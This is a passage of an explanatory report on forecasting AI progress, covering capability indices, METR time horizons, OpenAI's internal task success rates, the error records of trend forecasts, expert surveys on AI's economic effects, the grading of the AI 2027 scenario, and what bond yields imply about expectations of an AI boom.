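Epoch AI avoids the problem of units by giving its Epoch Capabilities Index no unit. It calculates the index with item-response theory, the method exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. This method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model can get a score without taking every test. However, the score has no everyday meaning. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 at its launch and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but no one can translate the two-point difference into work done.

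A single overall score also leaves out differences between fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, gives a separate score for each. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164, so a programmer who chose Astra for its higher overall index would have picked the weaker model for the job.

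Epoch AI has measured growth of about 14 points a year in the index since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some forecasters convert these points into time horizons. Naam reports that in METR's sample, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to about five index points. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year is one every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's results, but this is weak confirmation because the five-point rule comes from models METR had already measured.

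The index is useful for spotting changes in speed, but the result depends on the last few models. Anthropic first reported that its own index had sped up 1.7-fold. METR's figure, discussed in the previous section, was 1.9. It is higher because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### Half the time is not reliable

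A 50% horizon is an average over tasks, and a model tends to either solve or fail a given task consistently. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always solved about a third of them, always failed about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's curve would predict if every attempt were independent. A firm that does the same kind of job every week can therefore find out which jobs the model always gets right, but trying again is less likely to fix a failure than the 50% figure suggests.

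Few employers would give a model work that it fails half the time unless they could easily catch the failures. The 80% horizon is closer to what they need, and for Opus 4.5 it was about a tenth of the 50% horizon. The fitted curve gives roughly two minutes at 95%, but it is fitted mostly to the middle of the range and is not trustworthy that far out. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a single faulty task could then distort the result.

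METR says the trends at 50% and 80% reliability are very similar, so time horizons at higher reliability probably grow at about the same rate, but later. The trends can diverge for a while. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but was no better than older models at 80%. The 80% trend caught up quickly, and by the spring of 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours.

### What happened inside OpenAI and Google

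METR's tasks are tidier than most work because each has complete instructions and an automatic check. The people who did them were new to the material, so METR compares a two-hour horizon to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project would often need much less time. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on the automatic check.

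Companies that use AI heavily can measure how well it does their own work. OpenAI estimates how long a task would take one of its researchers and whether an agent completed it without help. In November OpenAI reported success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours.

METR's logistic formula can turn these figures into rough horizons. The middle of the longer range (about 5.7 hours) is exactly twice the middle of the shorter one (about 2.8 hours), so the fall in success between them gives β. The horizons can then be calculated as in the Opus 4.5 example.

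| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

*The last two rows are calculated from OpenAI's success rates.*

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is fast, but slower than on METR's chart, and the horizon is only 2.2 hours, compared with a working week on METR's chart. The 80% horizon barely moved, but that result is fragile because it comes from extending a line through two points to much shorter tasks. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

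Naam, a technology writer who made this comparison in November 2026, considers the benchmark trends badly misleading about real work. Naam estimates the real horizon at 80% success to be about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figures to allow for unclear or impossible requests and broken tools. The estimate for Google, which published similar data with its Gemini Argon model, is about nine minutes. The horizons derived from the Epoch index are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

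Part of this gap is a difference in units. METR expected that an expert might do some of its tasks up to ten times as fast as the people it timed, so a nine-hour task on METR's scale could be a one-hour task for an OpenAI researcher. A factor of three or four remains, presumably because of unclear goals, missing context and stricter standards.

A fixed gap would only delay the arrival of a given ability. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each the delay would be about a year and a half. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If that continues, extending METR's line will overstate what AI does at work by more each year. Google's published data cover only one period, so they can't be used to measure growth.

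OpenAI warns that its success rates depend on the tasks researchers delegate as well as on the models, and that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. Suppose that researchers delegate only two kinds of task: monitoring training runs, where agents succeeded 79% of the time, and writing the code that serves models to users, where they succeeded 25% of the time. If monitoring makes up 30% of the tasks, the overall success rate is 41%. If its share rises to 50%, the overall rate rises to 52% although no agent has improved. Researchers who come to trust the agents may also give them harder problems, and the success rate would then understate the progress. So neither the growth at 50% nor the standstill at 80% measures the models' improvement alone. To measure that, OpenAI would have to rerun a fixed sample of old tasks with every new model.

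I would still give OpenAI's records more weight than METR's chart on how useful AI is in research now, since the records cover the work itself. METR's fixed tasks are better for judging the direction and rough speed of progress, because nobody picked new ones each month.

### Every exponential flattens

Nothing grows exponentially forever, as sceptics often point out when they see an exponential chart. Bacteria run out of food, and a new product runs out of people who don't own it yet. Growth of this kind usually follows an S-curve, which starts like an exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. But knowing this doesn't let us predict when the slowdown will come. A sceptic who raised the objection in February 2025, when the best horizon was about one hour, would have seen the horizon grow about 40-fold over the next year and a half.

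It is tempting to fit an S-curve to the data and read off the ceiling. Take a horizon that starts at one hour and at first doubles every four months. With a ceiling of K hours, it follows

horizon after t months = K / (1 + (K − 1) / 2^(t/4))

| Months | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
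| 24 | 64 | 60 | 49 |
| 32 | 256 | 204 | 113 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 506 | 167 |

After 16 months the three curves differ by about 7%. METR's interval for GPT-5 ran from 117 to 480 minutes, a factor of four. Measurements that imprecise can't tell the curves apart. Two years later, though, one path is at 167 hours and another at more than 1,000. An S-curve falls to half the value of the matching exponential only when it reaches half its ceiling, and by then the slowdown is already under way. METR doesn't fit S-curves because it sees no sign of slowing and because, with only the early part of the curve, tiny changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

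A forecaster can instead watch the doubling time. On an S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a quarter of the ceiling, growth is a quarter slower and each doubling takes a third longer, so a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 4.8. That change is about the size of the uncertainty in METR's January estimate, so it would take several new models to confirm, but it would show up well before the line looked flat.

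Limits on inputs are a better guide to how far capabilities can rise than the curve itself. Electricity projections suggest that computing power can't keep tripling every year. If so, forecasters have reason to expect slower growth from about 2027 or 2028, even if the curve looks straight today.

A crude rule can estimate how long a trend will last without any knowledge of its causes. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued that if a process has lasted L years, and we have no reason to think we are seeing it at a special moment, the chance that it lasts at least another T years is L / (L + T). Time horizons have been growing for about seven and a half years, since 2019, so by Gott's rule the growth has a 92% chance of lasting another eight months and a 50% chance of lasting another seven and a half years. The faster pace since 2024 is only about three years old, so its chances are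 82% for eight months and 50% for three years. The rule leaves out everything we know about chips, money and research, so these figures are a starting point to adjust.

### How wrong trend forecasts usually are

The record of other technologies gives a more solid basis for a range. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond collected the yearly costs of 53 technologies, from solar panels to industrial chemicals. For each past year they fitted a trend using only the data available up to then, extended it, and compared the forecast with what happened. Exponential trends were useful forecasts, and the size of the errors followed a regular pattern. In its simplest form:

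typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is how much growth in a single year typically differs from the average, τ is the number of years forecast ahead, and m is the number of years of data the forecast is based on. The τ under the root comes from good and bad years, which partly cancel out but still add up over time. The τ²/m comes from misestimating the average growth, an error that increases in proportion to τ and shrinks with a longer record. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, and the second is larger for longer forecasts.

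For AI, suppose the number of doublings in a year typically differs from the average by one. The table shows the factor by which a forecast would then typically be too high or too low.

| Years ahead | Record of 7 years | Record of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 3.0 times | 3.5 times |
| 4 | 5.7 times | 8.3 times |
| 7 | 13 times | 28 times |

*Calculated from the formula. The yearly variation of one doubling is an assumption.*

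At the current pace, the horizon (the length of task that AI can manage) should grow about tenfold over the next year, so a one-year forecast is useful even if it is off by a factor of two in either direction. A forecast for 2033 gives almost no information about the horizon.

Actual errors tend to be larger than the formula gives. Farmer and Lafond found that a good or bad year often carried over into the next, so errors cancelled out less than they would by chance, and they corrected for this. People also keep long cost records mainly for technologies that succeeded, which probably makes the sample look more predictable than new technologies in general. And costs are easier to define than the length of task an AI can do. Cotra's experience fits this pattern. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she extended METR's trend before Opus 4.6 came out and gave a middle range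 of 15 to 40 hours for the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra was already near the top of that range in September.

### Making a forecast

The most important choice is the measure, which should be as close as possible to the use that matters. Imagine a firm that maintains booking software for hotels and pays contractors for small repairs, most of which take about two hours. It wants to know whether AI could do them alone in six months. METR's 40-hour horizon suggests that AI can already do them easily, but OpenAI's internal records suggest that it can't do them reliably. The firm shouldn't rely on either. Instead, it tests every major new model on the same 60 repairs from its own records, and an experienced developer judges the results. Because a bad repair can stop hotels from taking bookings, the firm uses the 80% horizon.

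After a year the firm has four measurements, taken four months apart: 10, 14, 19 and 28 minutes. Fitted the same way as METR's data, they give a doubling time of about eight months. The firm extends the line by six months, half the length of its record, and gets about 45 minutes. Four measurements on 60 repairs leave a lot of uncertainty, so it allows a factor of two either way, a range of 23 to 90 minutes. Even the top of the range is below two hours, so the firm renews the contractors for six months instead of two years.

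Before the next model comes out, the firm also writes down what would change its mind. If the result is above 90 minutes, it will conclude that progress on its own work has sped up and test AI on live repairs straight away. If two models in a row show no gain, it will stop extending the line and look for the cause, such as old code that only the contractors understand. If it changes the mix of repairs in the test, it will start a new series, because easier repairs could otherwise be mistaken for a better model.

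## Expert forecasts: what people predict and how past predictions turned out

Human forecasters can allow, at least roughly, for things a trend line can't, such as a court ruling, a shortage of electricians or a manager who distrusts new software. If they give numbers and dates, anyone can check their predictions later. Most forecasts of generative AI's economic effect date from 2023 or later and cover ten years or more, so the clearest evidence of accuracy so far is for predictions about the models themselves.

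### What five groups expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked five groups to forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour.

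Respondents gave a best guess for each economic measure and, for some, a low and a high value. They also gave the probability of each of three scenarios for AI in 2030, then forecast the economy again under each one. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

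| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Growth, 2025–29, if progress is rapid | Growth, 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 62% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

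*Average probabilities and median forecasts of yearly GDP growth, from Karger and colleagues.*

Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect growth of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run, so a median of 2.5% is clearly more optimistic. The groups disagree most about growth in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress, but people within each group disagree more than the groups do. In that scenario, the economists' typical 80% range is 1.0% to 7.0%, or from less than half of today's growth rate to almost three times that rate. They also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% to 55%. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI.

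The researchers invited 4,866 experts, but only 147 (3%) finished the survey. People who spend eight hours on a survey about AI may take AI more seriously than their colleagues do. Only two of the economists came from the list of well-known names. The sample was also younger and more European than the people invited, though correcting for experience and region changed the results little.

The survey also closed before most of this year's advances. In METR's tests, the best model in February 2026 could already do half of software tasks that take a person more than a day, so the software part of the slow scenario for 2030 was close to happening four years early. It fell short because Karger and colleagues count a capability only when AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Still, the 39% chance economists gave to slow progress now looks too high.

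### Large advances and ordinary growth

Economists think substantial progress in AI is likely but expect economic growth to stay close to normal. The reason they gave most often was that new technologies take time to raise growth, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of energy and chips.

Slow adoption explains the forecast for 2030 well, but much less of the forecast for the late 2040s. In the rapid scenario, AI has surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, and firms then have 15 to 19 years to adopt it. Computers took about 25 years from the microprocessor to have their main effect, and they could do far less. An economist who still expects only one extra percentage point of growth must also believe in strong bottlenecks, such as work that customers or the law reserve for people.

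Some economists argued against double-digit growth from precedent, since no developed economy has sustained it. But the same argument could have been made against 2% growth in 1750. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the survey's organisers, reports that the respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs. A few of them doubted that GDP would still mean much if that happened.

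Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive. Differences between the AI scenarios account for only 5.2% of the variance (a measure of spread) in the forecasts, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). A simplified example shows how the figure can be so small. Suppose growth averages 2% in the slow scenario, 2.5% in the moderate and 3.5% in the rapid, and use the economists' probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The variance between the scenarios is then about 0.23. If growth typically misses its scenario's average by two points, the variance within the scenarios is 2² = 4, so the choice of scenario explains

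0.23 / (0.23 + 4) = 5%

The result depends on the belief that rapid progress adds little to growth. If the rapid scenario brought 15% growth, about the final-year figure in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the same calculation would give 83% instead of 5%. The variance within the scenarios also reflects wars, recessions and immigration, so the other 95% does not all come from AI.

### The growth forecasts of 2023

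Economists who made forecasts soon after ChatGPT appeared expected much more. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham lists 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The forecasts are not strictly comparable, because some are for labour productivity and others for total factor productivity or GDP, and some cover Europe or the world.

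Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs forecast that American labour productivity growth would rise by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek described a more optimistic path, which Cunningham converts to 2.8 points. The table shows what each forecast would have meant for productivity by 2025 if the gains had come evenly from 2023, on top of the 1.5% annual growth that the Congressional Budget Office then projected.

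| Path | Extra growth a year | Rise in output per hour, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | none | 4.6% |
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | 4.8% |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | 9.3% |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 points | 13.5% |
| What happened | | 7.4% |

*Calculated from Cunningham's figures and the official productivity data.*

Even if AI caused all the productivity growth above 1.5%, it added only 0.9 points a year, and the pickup began too early for AI to explain most of it. The optimistic forecasts therefore look too fast so far. Baily and colleagues assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive and that their work was 60% of the economy, which implies an 18% gain in productivity. The 30% was reasonable for many tasks, but workers used generative AI in only 5.7% of work hours by mid-2025, which implies a gain of about 1.7%. The forecast's main error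 was overestimating how quickly people would use AI for most of their work.

It is too early to call the Goldman Sachs forecast wrong, because its ten years begin only after "widespread business adoption". Its economists noted that past productivity booms began when about half of businesses had adopted a technology, and only a quarter of American businesses use AI. Tying the start date to adoption is realistic, but it means we may not be able to judge the forecast until sometime in the 2030s.

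### Scores for predictions about AI itself

Predictions about AI models can be checked within months. In a survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025, forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults, to reach 88% by the end of the year. The actual score was 81%. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the same forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

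Longer records are also mixed. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This 48% hit rate means little without knowing how hard the predictions were, since some, such as that companies will release new models, are easy to get right. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, by 2027. It finds three main predictions on track, two open, two too early to judge and one clearly wrong, which was that openly published models would fade.

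Forecasts that include probabilities can be tested better. If a forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them should happen. Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of 2026. That has not happened, but a single forecast can't show whether 10% was a good estimate.

Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon is easier to check. On 14 January she gave a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, above the long-run trend of a little under 20 because recent progress seemed faster. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. By late November METR's chart put the leading models at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the January forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7 and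 the revised guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The comparison is rough because METR had replaced its longest tasks by then. The revised guess relied on one very noisy measurement.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, which is now close. It defined this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which was sceptical of the forecast. AI now meets that standard in mathematics. But METR found in October that AI still mainly assisted Anthropic's researchers, so it is harder to argue that AI meets the standard in most disciplines.

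### AI 2027

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In it, AI automates programming early in 2027, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly everything) by the end of the year. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a similar scenario in 2021. Four years later, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* called the earlier scenario a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history.

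| What AI 2027 or its model predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI revenue of $18 billion a year by late 2025 | about $20 billion |
| A company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | no sign of it |
| Leading company's revenue of $55 billion a year in 2026 | OpenAI about $50 billion, Anthropic expecting to reach $100 billion |
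| AI speeds up research on algorithms 1.9-fold by the end of 2026 | METR estimates that Anthropic's overall progress about doubled, mostly because of AI |
| 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026 | about four hours in the spring |

The last prediction will almost certainly fail. Even with a doubling every 3.6 months, four hours in April would grow to about 19 by December, well short of the predicted 120.

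In February 2026 the authors judged that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They first averaged the predictions within each subject. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The grade therefore depends heavily on the weighting the authors chose. A second review, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), put the pace at 70% to 90%. The scenario's worst miss was public attention to AI, which had hardly changed in the survey the authors chose to measure it.

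Critics have most strongly challenged the scenario on how much AI speeds up research. In an exchange in the newsletter Second Thoughts, a co-author of the scenario accepted that its score on this measure was very low, but said this was mainly because the estimate for early 2025 had been lowered. That explanation is fair, but it means the scenario started from too high a figure.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the group changed its forecasts again. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had expected an AI that surpasses human AI researchers around 2030 and now expects it in 2027.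 According to Zvi, Kokotajlo had given the recent acceleration only about a 4% chance.

A median forecast that moves by years within months shows that the evidence constrains the date only loosely, though it is good practice to update a forecast when evidence arrives. Kokotajlo's forecasts have been too high on some measures and too low on others. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also underestimated the recent acceleration. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR estimated about 2 times.

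### The dispute over timing

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made one of the largest recent changes in forecast. Patel used to give a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalls arguing for a year and a half that models lacked basic learning abilities and that this limited their use at work. In November 2026, Patel predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

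Patel's main reason was progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but three years later they were solving famous open problems. Patel thinks AI research resembles that kind of mathematics, because both reward persistence and have many untried good ideas. But research ideas are much harder to check than proofs, which weakens the comparison. If AI kept proving theorems but stayed poor at choosing which experiments to run, Patel would have reason to return to the earlier view.

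Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion in which Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than the host expected. Both think society needs a plan for very capable AI. They disagree about how likely it is that better AI could keep speeding up AI research on a fixed stock of computers, so that ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

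Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how much progress researchers can get from the same computers. Erdil should move toward Kokotajlo's view if a company's models improved faster with each of several generations, even though the company had not expanded its computing power for experiments. Kokotajlo should move toward Erdil's view if AI agents did most of a company's research and progress stayed at its old pace. Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and robots will be able to fold laundry at about human speed.

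Other researchers see less acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which released richer data than METR could publish about Anthropic, found only a small increase in its own pace on a measure similar to METR's. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each further unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last, and conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

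The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sees AI as a "normal technology" that will change work deeply, but only as fast as people and institutions adapt. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he says this holds unless there is a break such as self-improving AI. He also doubts that any laboratory milestone would put everyone out of work at once, so a laboratory result alone would probably not settle for him whether AI is a normal technology.

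Economists who expect ordinary growth would need different evidence to change their minds. Those in the survey expected 3.3% growth in 2025–29 even with rapid progress, so several years above 4%, with gains well beyond data centres, would suggest that they had underestimated AI's effect on the economy. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a press report that most economists see little sign of AI disrupting jobs but have begun to take seriously the possibility that it soon could. In July 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith still found productivity growth "decently robust" but "nothing really amazing" (Noahpinion, *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*).

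### Shared evidence and interests

The 14 growth forecasts provide much less evidence than 14 independent forecasts would, because several share methods or assumptions. According to Cunningham's summaries, the forecasts from the European Central Bank and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, and one from the International Monetary Fund, use Acemoglu's method or some of its inputs. The Bank for International Settlements assumed 1.5 extra points of growth because Goldman Sachs and Baily and colleagues had suggested similar figures. If Acemoglu's estimate that 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating is too low, several of the other forecasts are too low as well.

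The November revisions also share a source. Patel, Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts at about the same time, and the AI Futures Project names METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic as its biggest single influence. Mother Jones describes the people who worry most about AI as a small world in which some of the best-known forecasters are friends, colleagues or, in one case, spouses. It also reports that Anthropic offered a co-author of METR's report a job during the work, which the co-author declined. The forecasts may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasters had worked separately.

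Forecasters have different incentives. Anthropic and Google DeepMind benefit if investors expect capable AI, and AI safety groups attract money and attention when danger seems near. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much AI safety work, also paid for the survey by Karger and colleagues. But a forecaster's job is a weak guide to accuracy. Erdil led the project behind Cunningham's highest figure, 30% growth a year, and said publicly that he did not expect it himself.

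### What interest rates imply

Investors risk their own money on the future, so their beliefs are a useful check on experts' forecasts. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, long-term real interest rates (interest after inflation) would be high. People who expected to be much richer in 2040 would save less and borrow more now, which would push rates up. Rates would also rise if people expected AI to kill everyone, since savings would then be worthless.

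In a simple version of the standard theory, a bond that pays goods worth $100 in 30 years is worth $50 today if people will be twice as rich when it pays. At 2% growth they will be 1.81 times as rich, so the bond costs $55 and yields 2% a year. If growth stays at 2% for ten years and then jumps to 10%, they will be 8.2 times as rich and the bond is worth $12. If investors think this boom has a 20% chance, the price is 0.8 × 55.2 + 0.2 × 12.2, or about $47.

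| Chance of the boom | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| none | 2.0% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 3.7% |
| certain | 7.3% |

A one-in-five chance of an enormous boom raises the yield by only 0.6 percentage points. The bond is most valuable if the boom never comes, so investors who are unsure will still pay a high price for it. Market rates are therefore much better evidence against confident predictions of a boom than against a modest chance of one.

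American 30-year inflation-protected bonds yielded around 2.5% in 2025, which is consistent with Erdil's odds but far below what Kokotajlo's would imply. But government deficits and central banks also affect the yield, so it can't be used to infer a 20% chance. Most of the recent rise came in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, as the Federal Reserve fought inflation, so the timing doesn't point to AI either.

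Changes in long-term bond yields around AI announcements are more informative, since deficits rarely change overnight. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied the days around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that these yields fell, whereas rising expectations of a boom should push them up.

Markets can be wrong, and somebody who expects a boom in ten years may have to hold a losing position for most of that time. Workers who fear for their jobs may also save more, which would lower interest rates even if growth were about to rise. The economist Tyler Cowen still asks people who predict upheaval why they don't bet against the market. The podcaster Liron Shapira, who thinks AI is likely to end in disaster, took up that challenge in 2026 in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. The part about interest rates has the heading "Where Cowen Has Me".
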